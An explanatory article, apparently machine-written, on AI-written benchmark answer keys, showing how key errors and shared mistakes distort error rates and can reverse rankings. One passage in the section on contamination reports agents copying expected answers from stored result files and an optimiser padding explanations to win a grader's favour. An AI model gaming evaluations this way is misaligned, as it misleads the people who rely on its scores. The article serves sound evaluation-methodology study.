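# Benchmarks whose answer keys were written by AI models: what the scores mean once the tested systems are as good as the key's author

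## Why models write answer keys, and what makes the result circular

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers compare AI systems. Most items come with a reference answer, and together these answers form the answer key (its entries are also called "gold labels" or "ground truth"). The system under test is the model or agent whose error rate the researchers want to know. A grader decides whether each of the system's answers matches the key. The grader can be a person, another AI model, or a few lines of code that compare two letters. The share of items that the grader marks wrong is the system's measured error rate.

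For many benchmarks, an AI model (the labelling model) wrote all or part of the answer key. Its occasional mistakes hardly matter while it is far better than the systems being tested. Once those systems catch up with it, the score reflects the labelling model's mistakes as well as theirs, however carefully researchers run the test.

### Where answer keys come from

Answer keys have traditionally come from experts. In an elaborate example, described in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), specialists with at least five years of experience and no ties to the developers of the models being compared drafted the reference answers, and at least two more specialists reviewed each one. For items that need no special training, benchmark developers often pay crowdworkers for several answers and use the majority answer as the reference, which is then a consensus label. Computers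 can work out some answers. For *PS-HalluBench* (2026), which tests whether language models make things up about electric power systems, two authors prepared the answers independently and cross-checked them, using numerical solvers for the items that involved calculation. The key in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) was computed entirely from 45,441 experimental records of solar cells.

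This is slow work, and *PS-HalluBench* has only 200 items. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchMaker, a system in which a developer describes what the test should cover and a language model writes the question, a line of reasoning, the answer options and the correct choice. Each item takes 0.38 minutes and costs half a US cent, or five dollars per thousand. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) has 57,750 records with model-written answers, and the paper itself raises the worry about circularity.

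Besides the cost, few people are able to write the key for hard items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven existing benchmarks for wrong labels. To decide which labels were wrong, they used a model-written key, which GPT-5.4 produced by combining the judgements of several strong models. For one set of expert-written science questions, they assumed that every label was correct, because deciding between conflicting answers would have required specialists in each field.

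### Who wrote the key, and who checked it

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes one such key, for a benchmark of 54 source code directories, each with quality scores on a five-point scale. Senior engineers scored 15 directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. A strong model, tuned until its scores came within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then scored the other 39. Wahi argues against giving a language model this kind of authority and admits the inconsistency, but says the alternative "was having no benchmark at all". Human contract reviewers labeled the compliance suites in the same paper.

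The 0.3 is somewhat suspect because it comes from the same 15 directories the developers used to tune the model, and a tuned model usually does worse on other material.

Agent memory is another field with model-written keys. *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (2026) presents a benchmark of long travel-planning and debate conversations, for which a model wrote both the questions and the answers. The human check was a small expert audit, in which four volunteers with a background in computer science or the AI industry answered the questions for only four conversations. Their answers agreed with 98.25% of the model's.

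In BenchMaker, the labelling model also checks its own work. It reviews each part of an item as it writes, then answers its own question several times. If most of those answers differ from the key, the model compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one. This catches slips, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake that the model makes every time, because then the repeated answers match the key. As outside evidence, Yuan and colleagues report that 12 models' scores on a BenchMaker test correlate at 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with human annotation. But the correlation would be the same if every BenchMaker score were five points too low, so it is much stronger evidence for the models' ranking than for their error rates.

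The case closest to a safety classifier is *Truth in Contrast* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Luna labelled claims in machine-written biographies as correct or incorrect. Those labels were used to evaluate methods that estimate whether a claim is true from a language model's own likelihoods. Two of the authors, with web access, labelled a small sample themselves. On 109 English claims, the model agreed with the humans 75.7% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. The model's agreement with the humans was higher in German (85.9%) and Hindi (83.1%), on 71 claims each, but the humans worked from machine translations in those languages. With so few English claims, the 75.7% has a margin of roughly eight points either way, and even at the top of that range the model and the humans would disagree on about one claim in six.

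### What the score measures

Write S for the system's answer to an item, K for the answer in the key and T for the true answer. Three rates follow:

- the measured error rate is the share of items on which S differs from K;
- the true error rate, e_S, is the share on which S differs from T;
- the key error rate, e_K, is the share on which K differs from T.

A benchmark reports how often a system's answers match the key (K), but its readers want to know how often they match the correct answers (T). The two rates are the same if K equals T on every item. If a model wrote K, the score measures agreement with that model. A reader who takes the score for accuracy is assuming that the model that wrote the key is right wherever the tested system disagrees with it and, less obviously, that both are right wherever they agree.

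The first assumption, that disagreements with the key are the system's mistakes, is nearly harmless for a weak system, because most of them are. But when the system is as good as the labelling model, whose answer is right is exactly what's in dispute. If the system's answers were used as the key and the labelling model were tested against them, the score would be the same, because the same answers would match. The score therefore can't show which of the two is better. The labelling model's answers are the key only because the developer trusted that model when the benchmark was new.

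The assumption about agreement fails when the system and the key give the same wrong answer, because the grader then marks a mistake as correct. How often these shared errors occur depends on two quantities. The error overlap, t, is the share of the key's wrong items that the system also gets wrong. The matching rate, m, is the share of the items both get wrong on which they give the same answer. On yes/no items m is always 1, because there is only one wrong answer. A perfect system makes no shared errors, but it loses a point on every item where the key is wrong, so its score equals the key's accuracy, which is called the label-noise ceiling.

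Wahi's code suite is an example of this ambiguity. The system under test was a prompted language model that rated code. Its ratings matched the reference exactly 80% of the time on a 15-directory subset with human scores, and 51.9% of the time on all 54 directories. If the subset is the one the engineers scored, the ratings matched on 12 of those 15 directories and 28 of all 54, which leaves 16 matches on the 39 directories that the labelling model scored, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, since the developers had tuned the prompt on the 15. That is plausible, but the 39 also differ from the 15 in who scored them, and a labelling model that had drifted from the engineers' standards would produce the same drop. Human scores on some of the 39 would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

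### Faults that look similar

Several other things can make a benchmark score misleading, and they call for different repairs.

Contamination means that test questions or their answers have leaked to the system, usually through its training data. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers, typically for use in training) agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider this consistent with contamination or with over-optimisation for the benchmark. A leak can also happen during the test. Some of Wahi's agents found stored result files in their working environment and copied the expected answers. Copying gave a score of 100% on a suite where the same agent scored 68.1% in a clean environment. Fresh questions and a sealed environment deal with contamination but not with circularity, which arises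 just as easily on questions no system has seen.

Graders can also reward style instead of substance. In another of Wahi's suites, an automatic optimiser learned to pad the explanations with terms that the grading model weighted heavily. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no change in how precisely the agent identified defects. This can happen even with a flawless key, and fixing it means changing the grader.

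Other questions have no single right answer. Land and Bikel list duplicate options, answers that depend on a convention, and pairs of responses too close to rank. *Response drift across frontier large language models* acknowledges that one expert's reference answer cannot cover every acceptable reply to an open-ended question. A better labelling model would not help here, because T is not well defined. This problem is separate from circularity, which presupposes that a right answer exists and that the key may have missed it.

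### Writing the key and grading the answers

A labelling model writes the key once, before any system takes the test, while a grading model runs each time a system takes it. If the key is sound, the grader only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing, which is often much easier than answering the question. Without a key, the grader has to answer the question itself, or at least tell a wrong answer from a right one. The grader's ability then limits what the benchmark can measure, as the key-writing model's ability would have.

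The solar-cell study, *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured this using 4,530 free-text answers and a computed key. When the researchers withheld the key from the graders, the best grading model's agreement with the computed verdicts fell to a kappa of 0.557 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give). Supplying passages of evidence raised it only to 0.576. The same grader accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, and two smaller models that ran locally accepted 53.9% and 72.3%. The local models gave the top ranks to the systems that had answered from memory and invented their figures. An automatic grader without a key therefore has the same limitation as a model-written key, since both depend on whether the model is good enough to catch the tested system's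 mistakes.

### How soon a labelling model falls behind

Land and Bikel point out that developers rarely revisit labels after release, and that later benchmarks copy them, including the errors. The key stays as good as the model that wrote it, while the tested systems improve.

The best-known measure of that improvement is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put its doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). At that rate, the best models' horizon roughly triples in six months and grows about tenfold in a year (2 to the power 12/3.6 is about 10). A key written a year ago by the best model then available therefore comes from a model with about a tenth of today's best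 horizon. If the developers chose a small, cheap labelling model instead, its horizon was even shorter.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives a sense of how firm the 3.6 is. It reran the analysis with allowance for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of that size would put the tenfold gap between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That matters less for the age of a key, which depends only on the ratio between two models' horizons. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

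A tenfold longer horizon does not mean a tenth of the errors, because METR's tasks are mostly software work, and on an easy factual question last year's model and this year's may both be right. Progress is also harder to gauge where the answer is a matter of judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of them good enough. The best result, from Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". On such work, a labelling model may still fall short of the experts it replaces, and the code-quality scores are closer to this work than to a multiple-choice exam. A key can therefore be poor from the start, before any tested system has overtaken the model that wrote it.

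## What a wrong answer key does to a measured error rate

A faulty key distorts a score by an amount that depends on the key error rate (e_K), the error overlap (t) and the matching rate (m). One formula combines these with the true error rate, if each item has a single correct answer and the grader compares answers with the key accurately.

### The formula

Where the key is right, the grader's marks are right too. All the distortion comes from the items where the key is wrong, and on each of those one of three things happens:

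- The system gives the correct answer, and the grader counts an error that the system did not make.
- The system makes a shared error (the same wrong answer as the key), which goes uncounted.
- The system gives a different wrong answer. The grader marks it wrong, which happens to be true, so the count is unaffected.

The key is wrong on a share e_K of all items. The system is right on a share 1 − t of those, which adds e_K × (1 − t) to its measured error rate. It makes shared errors on a share t × m of them, which takes off e_K × t × m. Starting from the true error rate, this gives

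measured error = e_S + e_K × (1 − t) − e_K × t × m

or, with the terms collected,

measured error = e_S + e_K × [1 − t(1 + m)].

The bracket is the average number of errors that each wrong entry in the key adds to the system's count. It is 1 for a system that correctly answers all the items the key gets wrong, and −1 for a system that repeats all of the key's wrong answers. A key that is wrong on 5% of items can therefore shift a measured error rate by up to five percentage points in either direction.

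The shift is zero when t equals 1/(1 + m). The benchmark overstates the system's error when t is below this threshold and understates it when t is above. If wrong answers always match, as on yes/no items, the threshold is one half. On four-option items where the key's wrong answers and the system's are both random, m is one third and the threshold rises to three quarters. If wrong answers almost never match, the threshold is close to 1, and a faulty key can only make systems look worse than they are.

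Researchers in medicine and remote sensing have long had the same problem, because their reference standards are often imperfect. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, describes the same pattern for yes/no classifiers. Accuracy usually looks too low when the classifier's errors are independent of the reference's, and too high when the two are strongly correlated. In one of Foody's simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss gets a fairly high score on a standard measure of accuracy when 30% of the reference's labels are wrong and its errors are correlated with the classifier's. If the classifier is wrong wherever the reference is wrong, the formula gives a measured error rate of 20%, although the true rate is 50%.

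Overlap can matter a great deal even when both error rates are fixed. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a common arrangement in radiology, where a language model reads the written reports and its labels then serve as the key for testing an image classifier. In one of their cases, 30% of patients have the disease, the labels are right for 90% of both sick and healthy patients, and the classifier is right for 80% of both. Its measured sensitivity (the share it flags of the patients labelled sick) can then be anything from 61.8% to 91.2%, depending only on how its answers line up with the labels. (The paper puts the upper end at 81.6%, but that figure divides by the number of patients the classifier flags, not by the number labelled sick.)

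### Three systems on one benchmark

An invented benchmark has 2,000 items and a model-written key that is wrong on 100 of them, so e_K is 5%. When a system and the key are both wrong, they give the same answer nine times out of ten (m = 0.9). System A makes 200 true errors, including 80 on the 100 items where the key is wrong (t = 0.8). System B makes 100 true errors, as many as the labelling model, with 60 on those items (t = 0.6). System C makes 40 true errors, with 20 on those items (t = 0.2). The table also shows two limiting cases, a perfect system and an exact copy of the labelling model.

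| | A | B | C | Perfect system | Copy of the labelling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True errors | 200 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| System wrong, key right (marked wrong) | 120 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System right, key wrong (marked wrong) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers (marked wrong) | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer (marked correct) | 72 | 54 | 18 | 0 | 100 |
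| Total marked wrong | 148 | 86 | 102 | 100 | 0 |
| True error rate | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Measured error rate | 7.4% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

C makes fewer than half as many mistakes as B but still ranks below it. C gave the correct answer on 80 items where the key is wrong, and lost a point on each. B lost only 40 points that way, and 54 of its mistakes counted as correct because they matched the key. The threshold for m = 0.9 is about 0.53. A and B have overlaps above it, so they look better than they are, while C's overlap is below it, so C looks worse.

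The gap between B and C is only 16 items, which could be chance in a single test of 2,000. But a larger benchmark built the same way would have the same expected rates, 4.3% and 5.1%, so adding items would only make the wrong order look more certain.

A very good system makes too few mistakes to have a high overlap with the key's errors. C has 40 errors, so it can be wrong on at most 40 of the key's 100 wrong items. Even at that maximum, the grader would mark 64 of its answers wrong (60 correct ones, plus four that are wrong in a different way from the key). The benchmark must overstate the error of any system whose true error rate is below e_K/(1 + m), which is 2.6% here. This includes any system with well under half the key's errors, although the size of the overstatement is uncertain.

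A reader also can't use the formula to recover the true error rate from the measured one alone. Suppose the reader knows that C's measured error rate is 5.1%, e_K is 5% and m is 0.9. C's true error rate is 0.1% if it gets all of the key's wrong items right, and 9.6% if it gets them all wrong. Correcting a score therefore requires both the key's error rate and an estimate of how the system does on the items where the key is wrong, which the score doesn't provide.

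### The label-noise ceiling

The perfect system in the table scores 95%, which is the benchmark's label-noise ceiling. Correct answers earn points only on the 1,900 items where the key is right. A system can score above 95% only through shared errors, by giving the same wrong answer as the key on some of the remaining items.

B matches the key on 1,914 items, a score of 95.7%, so it must share at least 14 errors with the key. It actually shares 54, because it also missed 40 items that the key has right. A shares even more errors, 72, although its score of 92.6% is below the ceiling. A score above the ceiling therefore proves that a system shares errors with the key, but a lower score doesn't rule this out.

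If B became perfect, its measured error would rise from 4.3% to 5.0%. If C became perfect, its measured error would fall only from 5.1% to 5.0%, even though all 40 of its remaining mistakes would be gone. The copy of the labelling model scores 100%, although it is exactly as inaccurate as B.

*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished a turn, estimates how high a model can score without matching errors in the labels. Each clip has two sources of label evidence. A human listener's check put label accuracy at 99.3% on the 62.3% of test clips where the sources agree, and at 93.5% on the rest. The weighted average gives a ceiling of 97.1%, and the paper warns that a measured accuracy much above this "would mean agreeing with labeller error". Its best model scores 86.13%, so the ceiling is not yet a practical concern.

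The ceiling estimate rests on 197 clips and one listener, which leaves a margin of a couple of points. The listener also made mistakes, which carry over into the estimate. On three clips, all seven labellers disagreed with the listener, and the researchers sided with the labellers after listening again.

The ceiling can also be much lower for rare cases than for the benchmark as a whole, because even a low rate of false alarms among the common cases can add many wrong entries to the key's short list of rare ones. In another simulation by Chavoshi and colleagues, a perfect classifier examines 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease. The labelling model finds all 1,000 but also labels a tenth of the 9,000 healthy patients as sick. The key is then wrong on 9% of patients, and the classifier's overall measured error is 9%, as the formula predicts. But the key now lists 1,900 patients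 as sick, and the classifier flags only the 1,000 who really are, so its measured sensitivity, or detection rate, is 53%. (The paper's abstract gives the 53% for labels that are right about 95% of healthy patients, but the same arithmetic gives 69% in that case.) Similarly, if 90% of patients are sick and the labelling model misses a tenth of them, the perfect classifier seems to recognise only about 53% of the healthy patients.

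Shared errors also affect comparisons below the ceiling. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, the reward model that Land and Bikel singled out, ranks high on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and its agreement with wrong labels was 40 points higher than that of its peers. If one label in twenty on a benchmark were wrong, a difference of that size would put a model's score two points above its peers' scores, even if they all judged the correctly labelled items equally well.

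### How a better system comes to rank lower

If m is the same for two systems, the formula gives a simple expression for the gap between them. For B and C it is

measured gap (C minus B) = (e_C − e_B) + e_K × (1 + m) × (t_B − t_C).

C's true error rate is 3 points lower than B's. The last term adds 5% × 1.9 × 0.4, or 3.8 points, so C's measured error rate is 0.8 points higher than B's. If the two systems had the same overlap, this term would be zero and the measured gap would equal the true one, however many errors the key contained.

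Medical statisticians have found the same thing when comparing two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. With a model-written key, this is likely when one tested system resembles the model that wrote the key and the other has surpassed it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as the judge inflates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, as the key does for A.

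In the most extreme case, a wrong answer key completely reverses the ranking of the tested systems. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove this for yes/no questions in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (ICLR 2025). Their proof applies when every tested system is strictly better than the model that wrote the key, meaning that it is right on every item that model gets right and on some others too. The more accurate of any two systems then always gets the lower score.

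Every system is right on the items where the key is right, so all systems match the key there. On the items where the key is wrong, there is only one wrong answer, so a system matches the key exactly when it is also wrong. Each system therefore scores the key's accuracy plus its own true error rate, and its measured error is e_K − e_S. The formula gives the same result, since m is 1 and t is e_S/e_K.

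Suppose a yes/no key has 100 wrong entries, and three systems make 80, 40 and 10 mistakes, all on items where the key is also wrong. Scored against the key, they have 20, 60 and 90 errors, so the best system ranks last. On items with several options, the measured error rate is e_K − m × e_S, where e_K and e_S are the true error rates of the key and the system, and m is the share of the system's mistakes that match the key's wrong answer. The order still reverses as long as m is about the same for all the systems.

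The argument is weakest in assuming that the systems are strictly better than the labelling model, meaning that they are right on every item it got right. Dorner and colleagues defend this assumption with earlier research on classifiers, which found that when one classifier beats another on real data, it is mostly right wherever the other is. That finding allows for exceptions such as C, which made half of its 40 mistakes on items that the labelling model got right. Such mistakes correctly lower a system's score, which works against the reversal. C still falls below B, but A stays in last place.

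To see what happens with real answers, the researchers used MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, for which they had the correct answers. They used GPT-4's answers, 84% of them correct, as the key. They then tested Claude Sonnet, which was more accurate than GPT-4, and two fictitious systems made by correcting enough of Sonnet's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5 and 10 percentage points. Scored against the GPT-4 key, the three ranked in reverse order of accuracy, with the most improved version last. The experiments date from 2024 and the models are long out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on their age.

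Correcting one of Sonnet's mistakes loses a point if GPT-4 made the same mistake, gains a point if GPT-4 was right, and leaves the score unchanged if GPT-4 made a different mistake. The reversal therefore means that, on the questions where Sonnet's answer was corrected, GPT-4 had made the same mistake more often than it had been right. This is some evidence of how similar the two models' mistakes were, but only for this pair of models.

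The other experiment used real models. It scored the ten highest-scoring models on HELM, a public leaderboard, as of July 2024 against the answers of Llama-3 70B, which were 79% correct. Llama-3 70B was one of the ten, and it matched all of its own answers. The ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed as in the first experiment. This result is probably the better guide to practice, because real systems differ from each other by more than a single list of corrected answers.

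### High agreement does not protect a ranking

Developers often defend a model-written key by reporting how well it agrees with experts. Dorner and colleagues show that this agreement guarantees little. They define agreement as the share of items on which the model-written key leads to the same mark, correct or incorrect, as a perfect key would. For yes/no items, this equals the key's accuracy. With more options it can be slightly higher, because a system that gives a different wrong answer from the key's is still rightly marked incorrect.

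Agreement does not show whether the wrong marks help or hurt a system. In the running example, agreement is nearly the same for all three systems, at 95.4% for A, 95.3% for B and 95.1% for C. But 72 of A's 92 wrong marks are mistakes marked correct and 20 are correct answers marked wrong, so A appears to make 52 fewer errors than it does. Most of C's 98 wrong marks are correct answers marked wrong, and C appears to make 62 more errors than it does.

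If agreement is r, a share 1 − r of the marks is wrong. In the worst case, these errors all raise or all lower a system's score, which is then off by 1 − r. Two systems' scores can be off in opposite directions, so their ranking is certain to be right only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is ten points at 95% agreement. Because leading models often differ by only a point or two, Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement would have to exceed 99% for every system under test, unless one can assume something more about the errors. By this standard, the agent-memory benchmark whose answers matched those of human volunteers 98.25% of the time could guarantee the order only of systems more than 3.5 points apart, even if the volunteers were always right.

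The ten-point swing is a worst-case bound that real errors will rarely reach. It would require every wrong mark on the weaker system's answers to raise its score and every wrong mark on the stronger system's answers to lower its score. In the example, the swing between B and C is 3.8 points. The errors there still favor the weaker system, for the ordinary reason that the stronger system is right more often on the items where the key is wrong.

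### Random errors compress, systematic errors reorder

Some key errors have nothing to do with what the systems find difficult. A clerical slip that swaps two letters is an example. A system then does as well on the items where the key is wrong as on any others, so t equals its true error rate e_S. The formula becomes

measured error = e_K + e_S × [1 − e_K × (1 + m)].

All systems now have the same starting penalty, e_K, and the differences between them shrink by the same factor. If the 100 wrong entries in the running example were random in this sense, A, B and C would have measured error rates of 14.1%, 9.5% and 6.8%. All three are much too high, but their order is right and the gaps between them are about nine tenths of their true size.

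*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives this factor for yes/no labels as 2q − 1, where q is the accuracy of the labels. The expected gap keeps its sign as long as q is above one half. A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance, so a noisy key requires a longer test. Under the standard bound used in the paper (Hoeffding's inequality), the number of items needed is proportional to 1/(2q − 1)². Labels that are 95% accurate therefore require about a quarter more items than perfect labels, and labels that are 60% accurate require 25 times as many.

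With enough items, even a very bad key can rank systems well. Dorner and colleagues repeated their MMLU comparisons with labels that were correct 60% of the time and a random wrong option otherwise. The order of the ten leaderboard models barely changed. These labels distorted the ranking less than Llama-3 70B's labels did, although 40% of them were wrong, compared with 21% of Llama-3 70B's. But a perfect system would appear to fail 40% of the questions under the random key, so an error rate measured with it is useless unless corrected.

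FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, seems to be a real case of errors that lower scores without reordering systems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, so the errors did not come from a labelling model. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's page on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI, the June 2026 revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. If all of those faults had made the reference answer wrong, a perfect system would have scored only 58% on the original version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the revision, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. The ranking changed little because the answer to such a problem is often a specific number or expression, and a model that makes a mistake is unlikely to arrive at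 the same wrong answer as a mathematician who made a different one. This means m is close to zero, and hardly any system gains from shared errors.

A labelling model's mistakes are less likely to be random. It tends to fail on hard or misleading items, many of which also trip up other models. Dorner and Hardt describe how this can affect a comparison of two classifiers on yes/no items. Only the items that exactly one classifier gets right can affect the gap between them. If the labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right, the better classifier scores higher in expectation. If the labels are sufficiently less accurate on the better classifier's items, the worse one scores higher in expectation, and adding more data makes that wrong ranking more likely. Their example is a worse classifier that has trained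 on part of the test set. A key written by a model that resembles the worse system can have the same effect even if that system never trained on the test set, because the items that only the better system gets right include some that the worse system and the key both got wrong.

Randomly flipping labels is a common way to check whether label errors matter, but it does not test for errors that the tested systems share. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which compares the safety of models across countries, randomly flipped its automatic judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, using rates based on how often the judge had disagreed with the validation labels, as well as higher rates. The rankings remained stable, with average rank correlations between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. But random flips preserve order in expectation, so this result was likely whatever the judge's real mistakes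 looked like. The paper says that the result does not rule out systematic bias. A more demanding simulation would put the wrong labels on items that the tested systems also get wrong, but making it realistic would require knowing how often models make the same mistakes.

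## How often models make the same mistakes as the answer key

The running example assumed values for the error overlap (t) and the matching rate (m). Anyone with trusted labels for some of the items can measure both, and several groups have measured closely related quantities on many models. Their results suggest that the example's matching rate of 0.9 is high but plausible for strong models.

### Estimating the two rates

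The calculation uses items whose correct answers come from a trusted source, usually experts. Among the items the key gets wrong, a developer counts how many the system also gets wrong (for t) and how many of those wrong answers match the key's (for m).

The bracket in the formula, 1 − t(1 + m), can be calculated directly as an average over the items the key gets wrong, counting +1 for each correct answer, −1 for each shared error and 0 for each different wrong answer. For system A it is (20 − 72)/100, or −0.52. Multiplying by the key error rate of 5% gives a shift of −2.6 points, from A's true error rate of 10.0% to its measured 7.4%.

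A random sample of 200 items from this benchmark would contain only about ten wrong entries, too few to estimate the shifts precisely. Even if the developer knew the key error rate exactly, the estimated shift for A would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. For B, the true shift is −0.7 points and the margin is about three, so the developer could not tell from the sample whether the key raises or lowers B's score.

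A cheaper method is to give the labelling model and the system an existing test that has trusted answers and on which both make many mistakes. The estimate applies to the new benchmark only if the two models' mistakes overlap to the same degree there. Most published measurements use this method.

These measurements are easy to misread because t is a share of the key's errors, not of the tested system's errors. System C repeats only a fifth of the key's errors, but half of C's own errors are on items that the key gets wrong. Studies of shared errors usually treat the two models alike, so to get t, a reader has to divide the share of items that both models get wrong by the share that the labelling model gets wrong.

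### Matching wrong answers on public leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the largest set of measurements, covering more than 350 models. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the average across 349 models was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance, which is lower because most questions there have ten options. On both leaderboards, nearly every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

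More accurate models matched more often. On HELM, the paper's regression implies a matching rate of about 74% when two models from different companies are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. At two standard deviations it implies about 92%, close to the 0.9 in the running example, but a fitted equation is not very reliable that far from the average.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions with an expert-validated key. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If that figure is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, then two models that missed the same question would give the same wrong answer at least three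 quarters of the time.

*Correlated Errors* also tested circularity directly. It used the answers of each company's most accurate HELM model as the key, then compared every other model's score under that key with its true accuracy. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that wrote it, most of all those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

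Errors in the key almost unavoidably lower the scores of stronger models, but the inflated scores of weaker models are evidence that they share those errors. On a four-option test, a system that guesses at random matches a wrong answer in the key as often as a right one, so its score is about right. A better system whose mistakes were unrelated to the key's would score too low. A weaker system can therefore gain from the key's mistakes only by repeating them more often than chance. The size of the gain differed between models, and the researchers recommend using correct answers to calibrate the error rate for each pair of model and judge.

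### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most items simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

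Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ on items with k options, it is

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term covers items that both models get right, and the second covers items on which both happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies would predict, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a near tie between two options does not count as a firm choice.

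If the items in the running example have four options, the three systems compare with the key as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement with the key | 92.6% | 95.7% | 94.9% |
| Chance agreement | 85.7% | 90.3% | 93.1% |
| CAPA | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

C agrees with the key more often than A does, but only because C is more accurate. After correction for chance agreement, C is by far the least similar to the key of the three models. Observed agreement can be measured without trusted labels, but the correction requires them because it uses the accuracy of both models.

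Goel and colleagues first applied CAPA to graders. Nine models, working without a key, graded free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the tested model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

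They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, which agrees with the leaderboard regressions. If the trend is real, shared errors become a larger part of the problem as both keys and systems improve.

### How much of the overlap is chance

Two models can fail on the same item by coincidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate coincidence from correlation using a standard identity. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

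share both get wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they both fail on a fraction p₁ × p₂ of items. Any difference between that product and the actual joint error rate comes from correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both fail on 0.5% of items. If the better model failed only where the other did, they would both fail on 5%, which is the maximum possible and ten times the independent rate. Both cases are consistent with the same accuracy figures, so accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate the joint error rate.

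Gorbett and colleagues applied this to 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether claims in five datasets were true. They counted a joint error when both models in a pair accepted a false claim. They took each model's verdict both from its text output and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With probes, both models accepted about 9% of false claims, and roughly half of these joint errors were coincidence.

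Coincidence accounts for so much of the overlap because the probes' error rates are high, at around 20%. It matters far less when the key is good. Suppose the labelling model and the system each err on 5% of items, and their errors correlate at 0.36, the probes' average within a model family. Both would then be wrong on 0.25% of items by coincidence and on another 1.7% because of the correlation. Dividing the total by the key's error rate gives an overlap of 0.39. System B's overlap of 0.6 would require a correlation of about 0.58, so the running example is on the high side.

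### A lower bound that needs no labels

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two models share some errors. It uses pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", of which exactly one is true. If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on their joint error rate.

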